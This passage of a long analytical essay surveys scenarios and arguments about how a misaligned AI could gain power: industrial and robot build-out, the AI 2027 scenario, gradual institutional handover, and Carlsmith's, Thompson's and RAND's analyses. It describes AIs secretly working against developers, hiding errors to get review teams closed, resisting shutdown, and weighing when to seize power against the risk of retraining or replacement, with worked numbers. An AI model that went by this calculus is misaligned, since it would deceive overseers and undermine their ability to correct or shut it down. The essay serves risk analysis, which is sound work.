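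Growth should also speed up, because robots get cheaper as factories make more of them. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. Suppose it takes three doublings and the first takes a year. The first three doublings take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the next three nine months. After about six years, the number of robots would be doubling in less than a week and would be roughly 260,000 times what it was at the start. Reaching that doubling speed would take about two years with one doubling instead of three, and almost ten with five. These figures assume that materials never run short and that costs keep falling at the same rate, so they mainly show how much the timing depends on how quickly costs fall as production grows.

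Even in this version, AI begins by directing human workers. This is Forethought's first stage because it requires better thinking but not better robots. An AI could advise each worker and coordinate whole industries. Forethought guesses that individual workers might become twice as productive and that better-run organisations might triple output. Another doubling could come from office workers moving into manual jobs. Together these changes would raise physical output about tenfold, after which the limits of human bodies would give companies a reason to switch to robots.

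Daniel Kokotajlo, the founder of the AI Futures Project, described the same stage in a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He said a company with superintelligent AI would buy car factories or form partnerships with them, since cars and robots probably need similar parts and materials. It would pay millions of people to work in special economic zones. These workers, each of whom he compared to a "moist robot", would need no construction training, because a superintelligence would watch through their phones and tell them where each part went.

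These workers would not have to believe in the AI or know the factories' eventual purpose. Wages would be enough, as long as the factories' owner could pay them. This is still co-option, but it is much simpler than winning over politicians or building a movement.

### AI 2027: institutions as a bridge

AI 2027, a scenario Kokotajlo published in April 2025 with the blogger Scott Alexander and other colleagues, describes how an AI might go from influencing institutions to having its own equipment. In one of its two endings, the leading company keeps racing and the AI takes over.

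In September 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain has an AI called Agent-4 that is secretly working against it. Researchers find troubling but inconclusive signs of this. A Chinese rival is only two months behind, and an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-5 is advising powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders by December 2027. It might be able to launch a coup, but people could probably still shut it down, so it prefers to work inside the existing political system. It gives excellent advice, slants some of it and trades favours. AI 2027 adds that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

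In 2028, Agent-5 uses this trust to get factories. It convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AI systems make the same case about the United States in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones with few regulations, and workers who have lost their jobs to AI come for the very high pay. Agent-5 directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month. The zones' economy would double in about a year on its own, but trade with the human economy makes it grow faster. An AI that stopped working with people as early as possible would lose that advantage.

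In the scenario AI 2027, some kinds of human cooperation matter for longer than others. December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future. Yet human workers are still building factories throughout 2028, and people realise only in 2029 that they are obsolete outside a few niche industries. Permission matters longest, at least formally, because in early 2030 Consensus-1, the joint successor to the American and Chinese systems, still gets it before expanding into areas where people live. In the middle of that year, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone.

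For more than a year, people do essential work without being able to stop what they are building. If all of them refused, the AI would be in serious trouble, but each worker has a well-paid job and each government fears the other. An AI's dependence on people would therefore keep them safe only if enough of them knew that something was wrong and could act together.

The dates in the AI 2027 scenario are not a current forecast. The scenario has AI matching the best human programmers, at lower cost, in March 2027. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median date for a similar milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

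### Hands, spare parts and chip factories

Robots are the least ready part of the industrial version. In their 2026 debate, Cotra and Lee discuss current production of about 10,000 humanoid robots a year, and Cotra agrees that they are "not very useful right now". The million robots a month in AI 2027 would be 1,200 times as many, or about ten doublings, although that figure covers various kinds of robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the price of the best humanoids at about $100,000 in early 2025 and compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person.

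Cotra and Lee disagree about what is holding robots back. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics for years, points to their bodies. Human hands have many touch sensors and heal after a cut, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week has to go back to the factory. He also mentions a company whose sidewalk delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier but still haven't, though the company has grown a lot. Cotra suspects the larger problem is the robots' brains, in which case better AI could make existing bodies much more useful.

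Coefficient Giving offers some support for Cotra's position, citing a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the largest models for robotic manipulation trained on only about 1% of the computing power used for leading AI models in other fields. The main limit appears to be data about physical tasks, which companies could collect faster as they put more robots to work. Sudden progress is therefore possible, though this doesn't show whether today's robotic hands are good enough. Kokotajlo answers that robots don't need to copy everything a body can do. Aeroplanes are useful even though they still can't heal themselves as birds can.

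Lee expects specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of many jobs, with a person doing the rest. If people's share of the work fell to 1%, the same workforce could support a hundred times as much output, but after that, growth would again depend on finding more people. The industrial explosion therefore requires robots that can also do the last few awkward tasks, such as crawling through a narrow space to connect a cable.

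Chips may be harder still. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart production. They would lack the workers' unwritten knowledge of how to set up particular machines. Similarly, if a mine in Chile produces an essential material, somebody or something has to be there to do the work that its machines can't.

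Cotra replies that companies will have a strong reason to train AI on this knowledge, because chip factories can't keep up with demand. She adds that a generally capable AI could work out missing details by trial and error, doing the job badly at first. She thinks AI systems that could survive and grow without people are more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives them less than a 10% chance within twenty.

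But a threshold short of full independence may matter more. Cotra guesses that the current AI population takes tens of millions of people to sustain. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI might be able to meet its needs with a small group of people, whether willing or coerced.

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander distinguishes between the bottlenecks sceptics expect to slow AI progress, such as a shortage of computing power, and those they expect to slow the automation of the economy, such as regulation and the time it takes to build factories. AI 2027 disputes the first kind, because smarter researchers can use the same computing power more efficiently. If AI becomes much smarter while factories remain slow to build, a superintelligence could still need human labour for a long time. This would give it more reason to work through people, even if it would rather do without them.

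### What level of capability each version assumes

The molecular version assumes a superintelligence that can do science far beyond what humans have achieved and can turn its designs into working machines with little laboratory work. Bostrom and the Sable scenario both place it after the AI has greatly improved itself. An AI with these abilities would barely need institutions, but a somewhat less capable one might get nothing useful from trying to build such machines.

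The industrial version can start with a less capable AI. Forethought's estimate of the first doubling assumes the physical technology of 2025, AI that can control robots as well as people control their bodies, and plenty of cheap AI labour to manage the robots. Superintelligence would speed up the growth. But the factories would need land, permits and investment, and they would be hard to hide, so the AI would need either people's approval or a way to stop people from interfering. In AI 2027, a superintelligent AI gets that approval through politics, though the scenario suggests that ordinary lobbying skill would have been enough.

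Running the whole supply chain without people requires more than a single scientific breakthrough or a large number of robots. Ajeya Cotra also describes a later stage, well beyond bare self-sufficiency, when people would be "worse than useless" for achieving any physical goal. By then, every country would rely on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to.

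In none of these accounts does an AI of intermediate capability openly build a rival industrial base while people could still stop it. Sable hides, Agent-5 wins the government's trust, and Bostrom's AI waits until it no longer needs secrecy. The second view therefore conflicts with the first less than it seems to. Its supporters expect the AI to depend on people only briefly and to end that dependence when it can, whereas the AI in Kastner's scenario keeps to politics by choice.

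## The view that people would hand institutions over unasked

In AI 2027, a misaligned AI has to lobby for its factories. Some authors think an AI would not need to lobby, because people give AI systems more access as the systems become more useful. *Takeover Not Required*, a March 2025 essay in a MIRI series whose authors speak only for themselves, predicts that "Humans will hand over the keys, willingly and enthusiastically". An AI that ended up running companies and public services in this way could later turn them to its own purposes, or use them to build a supply chain that people did not control.

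### Why the careful firm loses

The essay starts with the reasons companies adopt AI. In 2016, Google chose to let an AI from DeepMind manage energy use in its data centers, which cut the energy needed for cooling by 40%. Developers let their models write and run code, often with little oversight, and customers connect the models to their own tools and databases. Safety researchers used to debate how tightly developers would confine an advanced AI, and some imagined limiting it to a single text channel watched by trusted staff.

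Customers mostly choose the best AI they can afford and switch when a better one appears. AI also makes switching cheaper by converting the old data and rebuilding the software. The most capable system therefore tends to be the most widely installed. An AI able to threaten humanity would almost by definition be the most capable, so it would probably be running much of the economy before anyone knew it was dangerous.

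That last step assumes that developers sell their best systems. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that the top AI companies are developing models that some employees consider too powerful to ever release. If the companies use such models only internally, the first institutions to hand over their work would be the AI companies themselves.

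The essay uses the example of two imaginary investment firms with equally good AIs to show why caution loses. The first has a team that reviews every recommended trade, asks the AI to explain itself, and runs tests when the explanation is unclear. The second follows its AI blindly. Once AI reliably beats human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can carry out hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

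Suppose a trade earns $10 on average, and the first firm makes 100 trades a day while the second makes 1,000. Over a year of 250 trading days, the second firm earns $2.25 million more. If trading without reviews also caused one $50 million loss every ten years, the reviews would be worth their cost. But the first firm could spend nine years earning a tenth of what its rival earned, and its investors might leave before the loss came. If the AI had a hidden goal and traded honestly to gain trust, the trading record would never show a problem.

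The example leaves out the options of reviewing a sample of trades or limiting their size. A regulator can require every firm to do so, which removes the disadvantage within one country. Trading also suits the argument unusually well because its results arrive quickly and are measured in dollars. A ministry that let an AI redesign its schools would wait years to learn whether the redesign worked, so it would have less evidence for dropping its checks.

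### Why removal gets harder

The essay describes a hospital that saves 100 patients a week without AI and 200 with it. Removing the AI would only bring back a result everyone used to accept, but people would now see it as letting 100 patients die every week. With each stronger system, more would be lost by going back.

When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting the country's electricity for two minutes in his honour. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, so President Hoover led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights instead. The essay attributes as many as 90 deaths to the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and about 700 to the 2021 power failure in Texas. Anyone who proposed a blackout that harmful to stop an AI would have to convince the public that the AI was more dangerous, and some experts would surely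 disagree.

The comparison with electricity works better for AI in general than for any one system. If switching is as easy as the essay says, a hospital that distrusted its AI could replace it with a competitor's and lose little. A misaligned AI would be safe from replacement only if it was well ahead of its rivals or if they had the same fault. In that case, simply being useful would give it the protection that the AI in *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* seeks through a popular movement.

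### Institutions that no longer need people

Handing institutions over to AI could disempower people even if every AI did its job as intended. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. These institutions have also never been able to function without people, a less visible reason that Kulveit and colleagues think may matter more.

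Companies need workers, and the workers' wages let them buy what companies make. In the United States, pay for labour has made up around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need taxes, soldiers and officials, and they need most people to obey the law without being forced. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this dependence made states more responsive. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Even culture depended on people, because an ideology that destroyed its followers lost those who spread it.

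AI could remove governments' and companies' need for people. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would lose little revenue if its citizens were badly educated. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. Companies that kept people in charge would lose to companies that didn't, and people would stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make the switch to AI more necessary. The winning companies could then use their money to influence laws and public opinion.

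Fixing the problem in one place can move it to another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and gives the money to people who have lost their jobs. They can still buy things, but they now depend on the government for their income, and it no longer needs their taxes.

In the milder outcome, people might be richer than ever and still hold elections, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant. In the worse one, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until some could not afford to live.

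The argument shows that institutions would have less reason to serve people, but not that they would stop. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments look after them, partly because they vote. This is only a partial counterexample, because their societies still depend on workers. Another objection, made in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause would give people time to see what was happening while institutions still needed them.

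### Staff who can refuse

The need for people is most direct where someone has to carry out an order. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and a large workforce, and that this reliance spreads power through society. A leader who replaced these people with AI systems loyal only to him would not need supporters for a coup. Strikes would achieve little, because AI could do the strikers' work. The new ruler could also later replace anyone who had helped him.

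The report is about people who seize power, but replacing human staff with AI systems would also help a misaligned AI. An AI that wants to use an army today has to win over officers, any of whom may refuse or report it. If AI systems already held the officers' posts, it would have nobody to win over. The ruler who appointed those systems for their obedience would have no one else to call on if they stopped obeying. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which would restore some of the protection that a mixed human staff gives.

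Governments under pressure may make these replacements without much thought. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, suggest that a fragile state in a long war could lose so much of its administration that it would put AI into intelligence and decision-making roles. They call this part of their analysis speculative, and the scenario depends on such states getting access to highly capable AI.

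### How much authority AI has in 2026

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and how much money AI spends unsupervised. The striking figures from 2026 instead measure how much work AI does. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic said its AI, Claude, had written over 90% of the company's codebase as of September. That gives Claude a lot of influence over the software, but the figure doesn't show who decides what to build or when to release it. An AI developer is also probably well ahead of other companies in using AI.

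Elsewhere, adoption is uneven. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, the business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) writes that executives at companies that use AI heavily told him a few teams of two or three people had become ten to a hundred times more productive than a year earlier. He says this has led to infighting and confusion, without a company-wide boom. He also describes a trial in which Google researchers placed an AI agent on more than 20 teams for five months. The agent had its own account and as much access as a human teammate, and it could start work without being asked.

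The agent got a lot of work done, but it had little sense of rank or tact. It bothered senior people with minor problems, and when someone casually asked about a poster, it shared a draft that the owner had not wanted anyone to see yet. After an engineering lead told it in a team channel to stop talking, it privately messaged the lead, asking to take such feedback "offline". Mollick published this in the same month that a mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model proved the Riemann hypothesis, so a lack of raw ability is probably not what keeps AI out of management. An AI this clumsy would be bad at office politics, but it might still gain authority through handover, because a company that valued its work could reorganise around it.

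In government, AI can weaken people's influence without gaining any authority itself. American agencies have to consider public comments on the rules they propose. In a Government Accountability Office survey of 52 program offices, almost all said that comments had led to at least some substantive changes. Broughel (2026) explains in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* that a detailed comment used to take a lot of work to write, which showed that the sender had something at stake. AI makes such comments easy to produce, so agencies may start to ignore them all. Fake comments were common even before generative AI. The New York Attorney General found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fake.

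Broughel expects AI to make agencies busier without changing officials' incentives. The legal scholar Nick Caputo replies that Congress, the courts and the public could use AI to check on the agencies. Brown (2026) is more worried, and argues in *The Live, Dangerous, Lopsided Experiment of AI in Government* that AI use is making the US government less transparent and accountable.

### The 2026 dispute over delegation

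In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should delegate decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to such systems. She quoted a February interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said society would want to hand decisions to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He has also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions. Supporters of delegation cite self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers.

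Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Amodei replied on the day the report appeared that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He opposes letting AI govern society but often favours letting it complete a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, adds that he accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Her outlet, Axios, stood by the original report.

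Amodei's distinction is reasonable, but it offers little protection against the process that *Takeover Not Required* describes. A trading firm automates its trades and a hospital automates its diagnoses, each for good reasons. If enough organisations do the same, AI can end up with most of the authority in a society that never decided to let AI govern.

Some people in the industry already expect this. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation a "silent consensus". He says people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a developer at a large AI company who did not want AI to rule permanently but could see no other future after superintelligence. Teslo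 has estimated that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites that estimate as evidence that the view is mainstream there.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that any company has a workable alternative to handover. He thinks most of their leaders know that handover is unpopular and a poor solution, but the only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad is not building superintelligence. Developers who think handover is inevitable have less reason to prevent it, so their belief could help bring it about.

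### Whether organisations change too slowly

Ball himself rejects the consensus and thinks its believers have misjudged the pace. He says that if someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted much more unemployment and disempowerment than there is.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace set mainly by how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi similarly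 argue, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), that even AI with general human-level ability would not make it possible to run a government bureaucracy without people.

This is good evidence against a handover within a year or two. It is weaker evidence against one over several decades, since Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to reform so that society can benefit from AI sooner. A drug regulator that sped up its trials with AI would be following their advice and might also give AI more authority.

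The disagreement with *Takeover Not Required* depends largely on whether existing organisations have to change. A bank can take ten years to reorganise around AI if its competitors are equally slow. But if a new company run almost entirely by AI can take its customers, being slow will just put the bank out of business. Ball concedes that he could be wrong if autonomous AI companies begin to outcompete human ones. Governments face less competition of this kind and can refuse to license such companies, so handover would probably be faster in trading or software than in courts or hospitals.

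### Telling handover from co-option

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents. Deliberate co-option requires an AI that acts to gain authority. A practical way to tell the two apart is to ask whether any equally good system would have received the same authority.

Suppose the AI at the careful investment firm recommends closing the review team. If the AI reports its error rate honestly and the firm decides that the team costs too much, the closure is handover, even though it gives the AI more freedom. If the AI hides some of its errors to get the team closed, the closure is co-option. Anyone who sees only the recommendation can't tell which has happened, and once the team is gone, the firm may have no independent record of the errors.

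The AI's behaviour when people take authority back is also informative, but it can mislead. In the shutdown experiments described earlier, some models resisted, apparently to finish a task. An office AI might resist giving up its duties for the same reason, without any plan to gain power, while a misaligned AI might give them up at once because it expected to get them back.

### Why a misaligned AI could wait

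If people are going to give an AI more authority anyway, trying to take that authority early adds risk for little gain. The AI can do good work and wait for competition to push people to remove the checks on it. *Takeover Not Required* concludes that if a dangerous system needs time to gather power, people will probably give it that time, because they will disagree about whether the danger is real.

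Waiting is also risky, because developers regularly retrain and replace their models. Imagine an AI with a 5% chance of taking power now and a 90% chance in five years, when it would run far more of the economy. If it has a 30% chance each year of losing its position or having its goals changed, it has about a 17% chance of lasting the five years. Waiting then gives it about a 15% chance of success, three times its chance if it acts now. If the yearly risk is 60%, waiting gives it less than a 1% chance, so acting now is better. These numbers are invented, but they show that frequent replacement could lead a misaligned AI to act early, when it would be more likely to fail.

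An AI that expects its successors to share its goals could accept replacement and leave the waiting to them. If it writes most of its developer's code, it might have some influence over what they are like. Without that influence, waiting would be much less attractive if organisations were slow to hand over authority. If handover took thirty years, as it might if Kapoor and colleagues are right about the pace of change, the developer would replace the AI many times before it had enough authority to use.

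## The view that AI would bargain, comply or fail

If a misaligned AI could neither seize power safely nor count on lasting until people handed power over, it could still take what people were willing to give it and use that to get part of what it wanted. Sceptics about AI takeover think this would often be the best choice for an AI that was strong but not overwhelmingly so. Some also think an AI that tried for more would fail.

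### Getting rich within the law

A common argument on AI risk forums is that a capable AI would gain more by trading with people than by using force. If AI improves gradually, AI systems will for a long time be powerful but still have to reckon with people and with each other. Fighting during that period would use up a lot of resources and might end in ruin. An AI much more capable than people could become far richer than they are by selling its work honestly. It would have no more reason to rob them than Jeff Bezos has to rob a minimum-wage worker, who owns little that he needs and poses no threat to him.

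Such an AI would also have a lot to lose from weaker property rights. Younger people could easily take the savings of everyone over 80, but they don't, partly because everyone else would then fear being next. AI systems might have the same reason for restraint, since newer models will make them obsolete. And if AI systems came to own 99.999% of everything through trade, organising the theft of the last 0.001% might not be worth the trouble.

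That last step leaves out what people could do with their share. If they used it to build a rival AI, even 0.001% could be much more dangerous than its size suggests. However little people own, they also take up land that an AI might want for something else. An AI can only get rich if it keeps its earnings, which at present go to its owner. Developers can also train competing AIs, which would push down the price of its work.

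Whether trade is more profitable than force depends on the economy. Azar Gat argued in *War in Human Civilization* (2006) that for most of history war was profitable, at least for the rulers who won. The historian Richard Saller roughly estimates that three centuries of Roman investment in things like roads and irrigation raised output per person by perhaps 25%. Over the same period, conquest increased the population under Roman rule from about 5 million to more than 60 million. Industrialization made war less profitable compared with investment, because investment became far more productive and war tended to destroy the factories and skilled workers that made a territory valuable. An AI that could rebuild factories quickly and copy its best workers would lose much less by fighting, so conquest might become profitable again. The trade argument is therefore strongest while an AI still needs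 people's skills and equipment and can't easily replace them.

### Promoting strange values openly

In *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, Grace (2024) questions the usual picture of an AI that hides its goals until it can take over. She thinks there is a wide range of ability between one person's and a world conqueror's, and that an AI anywhere in that range would probably do better to promote its values in public. For example, an AI that liked red vertical stripes near the letter X could design a flag with that pattern for a cause likely to spread, or invent an emoji. If it talked to billions of people a day, it could treat its tastes as normal.

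Grace suggests that taking over 1% of the world might be worth about 1% of the future. If so, an AI with a 0.5% chance of taking over everything would do twice as well, on average, by securing that 1%. An AI that did this would also be easier to spot than one waiting for a chance to take over everything.

Developers tend to retrain a model that shows values they dislike, which makes this strategy less attractive. Over time, retraining could remove the AIs that are open about their values and leave those that influence people too subtly for anyone to notice. An AI could also try to persuade people now and take power later, perhaps with the help of the audience it had gained. Grace warns that many powerful attempts to change human values could come well before any AI was able to take over, and that at worst "we might effectively lose everything of value" through them. The AI she describes would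 work through people, as the first view predicts, but wouldn't plan to make itself impossible to shut down.

### An AI with a stake in human output

An AI powerful enough to steal without being punished would need some other reason not to steal. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) looks for such a reason in the economics of bandits and dictators. He assumes an AI that doesn't care about human welfare, wants resources and always gets them in whatever way uses the fewest resources. The AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own.

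He begins with a world in which governments can still punish the AI. The AI will buy its zinc if people would lose more by ignoring a theft than by punishing it. Otherwise it will steal the zinc, because it knows that nobody will punish it.

Thompson then considers an AI that is too strong to punish. In one version, people can move their production to a rival AI's territory, so the local AI has to limit what it takes. In the next, people have nowhere to go, but the AI still has a reason for restraint. Thompson takes this reason from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in his work on dictators that a ruler who expects to stay in power can collect more by taxing productive subjects every year than by looting them once.

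Let S be what the AI gets in the year it takes everything, s the smaller amount it can take each year afterwards, and T what it could collect every year by taxing. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the AI values next year's zinc compared with this year's. Taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ), while stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

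The right-hand side is the immediate gain from stealing, and the left-hand side is the discounted value of the output that stealing destroys. With invented values of 100 for S, 30 for T and 10 for s, the AI taxes as long as δ is at least 70/90, or about 0.78.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough not to steal, because it can keep backups and has no natural lifespan. But the risk of losing its position has the same effect as impatience, as it does for an AI waiting for handover. An AI that valued every year equally but had a 30% chance of losing power each year would have an effective δ of 0.7, so with these numbers it would steal. That risk might be small for the unrivalled AI in Thompson's model, but not for an AI that its developer could replace.

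In the bleakest version, the AI gets only one chance to take anything, so it has no future tax revenue to protect. People can respond by producing no more than they need to live on. An AI that wants more zinc then has to pay for it in advance, which it will do if it is patient enough to wait for delivery. Thompson adapts this argument from Peter Leeson's research on how producers in precolonial west central Africa dealt with bandits. Its weakness is that the AI can seize the mine even when there is no mined zinc to steal.

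Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three things at once: people can't punish the AI, they can't escape to a rival, and the AI is impatient. But his standard for avoiding catastrophe is low, because it can be met even if people lose control of their future. He accepts that the AI might enslave people and argues that it would keep them fed, healthy and educated if that made them more productive.

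The argument depends on the AI wanting what people make. Thompson defends this assumption with comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by leaving some work to others. A superintelligence might mine zinc better than people do and still prefer to use its computing power for harder engineering. Cheap robots would weaken that defence. If they could keep output at 30 a year after the AI had taken everything, s would equal T. The AI would then prefer taxing only if δ were at least 1. Since δ is always below 1 in the model, the AI would always steal.

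Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI, which would have little reason to rob people but might harm them by accident, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, but it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that needed nothing from them.

### Carlsmith's comparison of options

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes a more general way to work out when an AI would seek power. He starts with some preconditions. The AI has to plan and stick to its plans, consider seizing power as an option, and care about results far enough ahead for the power to be useful. In 2025 he wrote that existing AI agents already met many of these conditions.

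Thompson, by contrast, warns that training AIs to care only about the near future could backfire, because in his model impatient AIs are the ones that loot. Both views could be right, since a short-sighted AI has less reason to spend years acquiring power but might use any power it already had more destructively.

Once the preconditions hold, the AI compares its best plan for taking power with its best cooperative alternative. Carlsmith breaks this comparison into five parts:

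- how much the AI values the alternative
- how much it would value the power it could win
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way
- how likely it is to succeed
- how bad it would find a failed attempt

Carlsmith illustrates this with an employee who is thinking of hacking her company's payment system. She has about an even chance of getting away with it. If she succeeds, she gets $10 million but has to flee abroad under a new identity. If she fails, the police may catch her.

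Suppose that life on the run makes the $10 million worth only $6 million to her, and that she would give up $1 million to avoid the lying and stealing. Failure would be as bad as losing $3 million, and keeping her job is worth $2 million. The theft is then worth 0.5 × (6 − 1) − 0.5 × 3 = $1 million on average, which is less than her job is worth, so she keeps the job.

She would steal if her chance of success rose above 62.5%, or at the original odds if her job became worth less than $1 million to her, perhaps because she expected the company to lay her off. The AI's equivalent of the job is continuing to work under human control, which is worth less to a model that its developer is about to replace.

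One reader of *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* guessed that such AIs would consider cooperation worth almost nothing, because their values would hardly overlap with ours. If the employee's job were worth nothing to her, she would steal whenever her chance of success was above 37.5%. Developers could try to make cooperation worth more by promising an AI a share of the benefits, but the same reader doubted that people could successfully commit to such promises. An AI would have little reason to trust a promise that its developer could later break.

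According to Carlsmith, the classic arguments for AI takeover leave out most of this because they assume that taking over would be easy and that the AI would have many ways to do it. At a 99% chance of success, the employee barely has to think about prison. If she also had a hundred ways to get the money, she could probably find one that didn't trouble her conscience. In an example from Bostrom that Carlsmith discusses, an AI that has to make at least one paperclip takes over the world to keep checking that it has. This makes sense only if taking over has almost no downside for the AI.

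The value of power to an AI also depends on how the AI would win it. Carlsmith compares being handed a peaceful, flourishing kingdom with having to destroy one to rule it. An AI that still needed human workers would gain less from a war that killed them.

Carlsmith is not confident that takeover will stay difficult. He finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over everyone else if progress were very fast. Slightly weaker AIs could help prevent this by improving security and monitoring the stronger AI. But people would then rely on those weaker AIs, which might cooperate with the stronger one or stop following instructions.

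### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, studied the narrower question of whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove their own hypothesis that no scenario would show AI to be a conclusive extinction threat. They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for an AI to kill them all. They did not count a collapse of civilisation as extinction if anyone survived.

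The team examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The explosions would miss too many people, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

Disease was harder to dismiss, and the RAND report could not rule it out as a way for an AI to wipe out humanity, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to find the communities that isolated themselves.

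The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years, so enough of them could make the Earth uninhabitable. The required amount is less than the mass of plastic people make each year. But the AI would have to organise production on that scale and hide it from international monitors, and the report leaves unclear how AI would be instrumental in this.

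To succeed in any of the scenarios, an AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and a way to keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

The last two requirements conflict, because the AI needs people's help at the start but its plan removes the people who keep its electricity on. In RAND's disease scenario, the AI tracks down survivors after the infrastructure it runs on has probably failed. These plans also have stages that people could notice and interrupt, such as producing the gases or searching for isolated communities. These are good reasons to doubt a sudden extinction caused by an AI that depends on people, but they apply less to an AI with robots that can maintain power plants.

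### Losing control comes first

Critics of the study reply that an AI would not need to kill everyone to win. Conquerors usually show enough strength to make resistance look hopeless. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that gained control in a similar way could then take its time over whatever it wanted to do next. The critics also ask why a superintelligence would limit itself to three methods that human researchers had thought of.

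They are right that extinction is too high a bar. A government that served an AI's goals would satisfy almost none of RAND's requirements for extinction, yet its citizens might never regain control. RAND has since studied loss of control as its own class of risk, and how to prepare emergency responses to it, in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025).

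The Dutch comparison is less convincing as evidence of how easy a takeover would be. The bombing worked as a threat because the German army had already invaded and could bomb other cities. An AI without an army would have to get one, win over somebody else's, or make a threat that people would believe without one.

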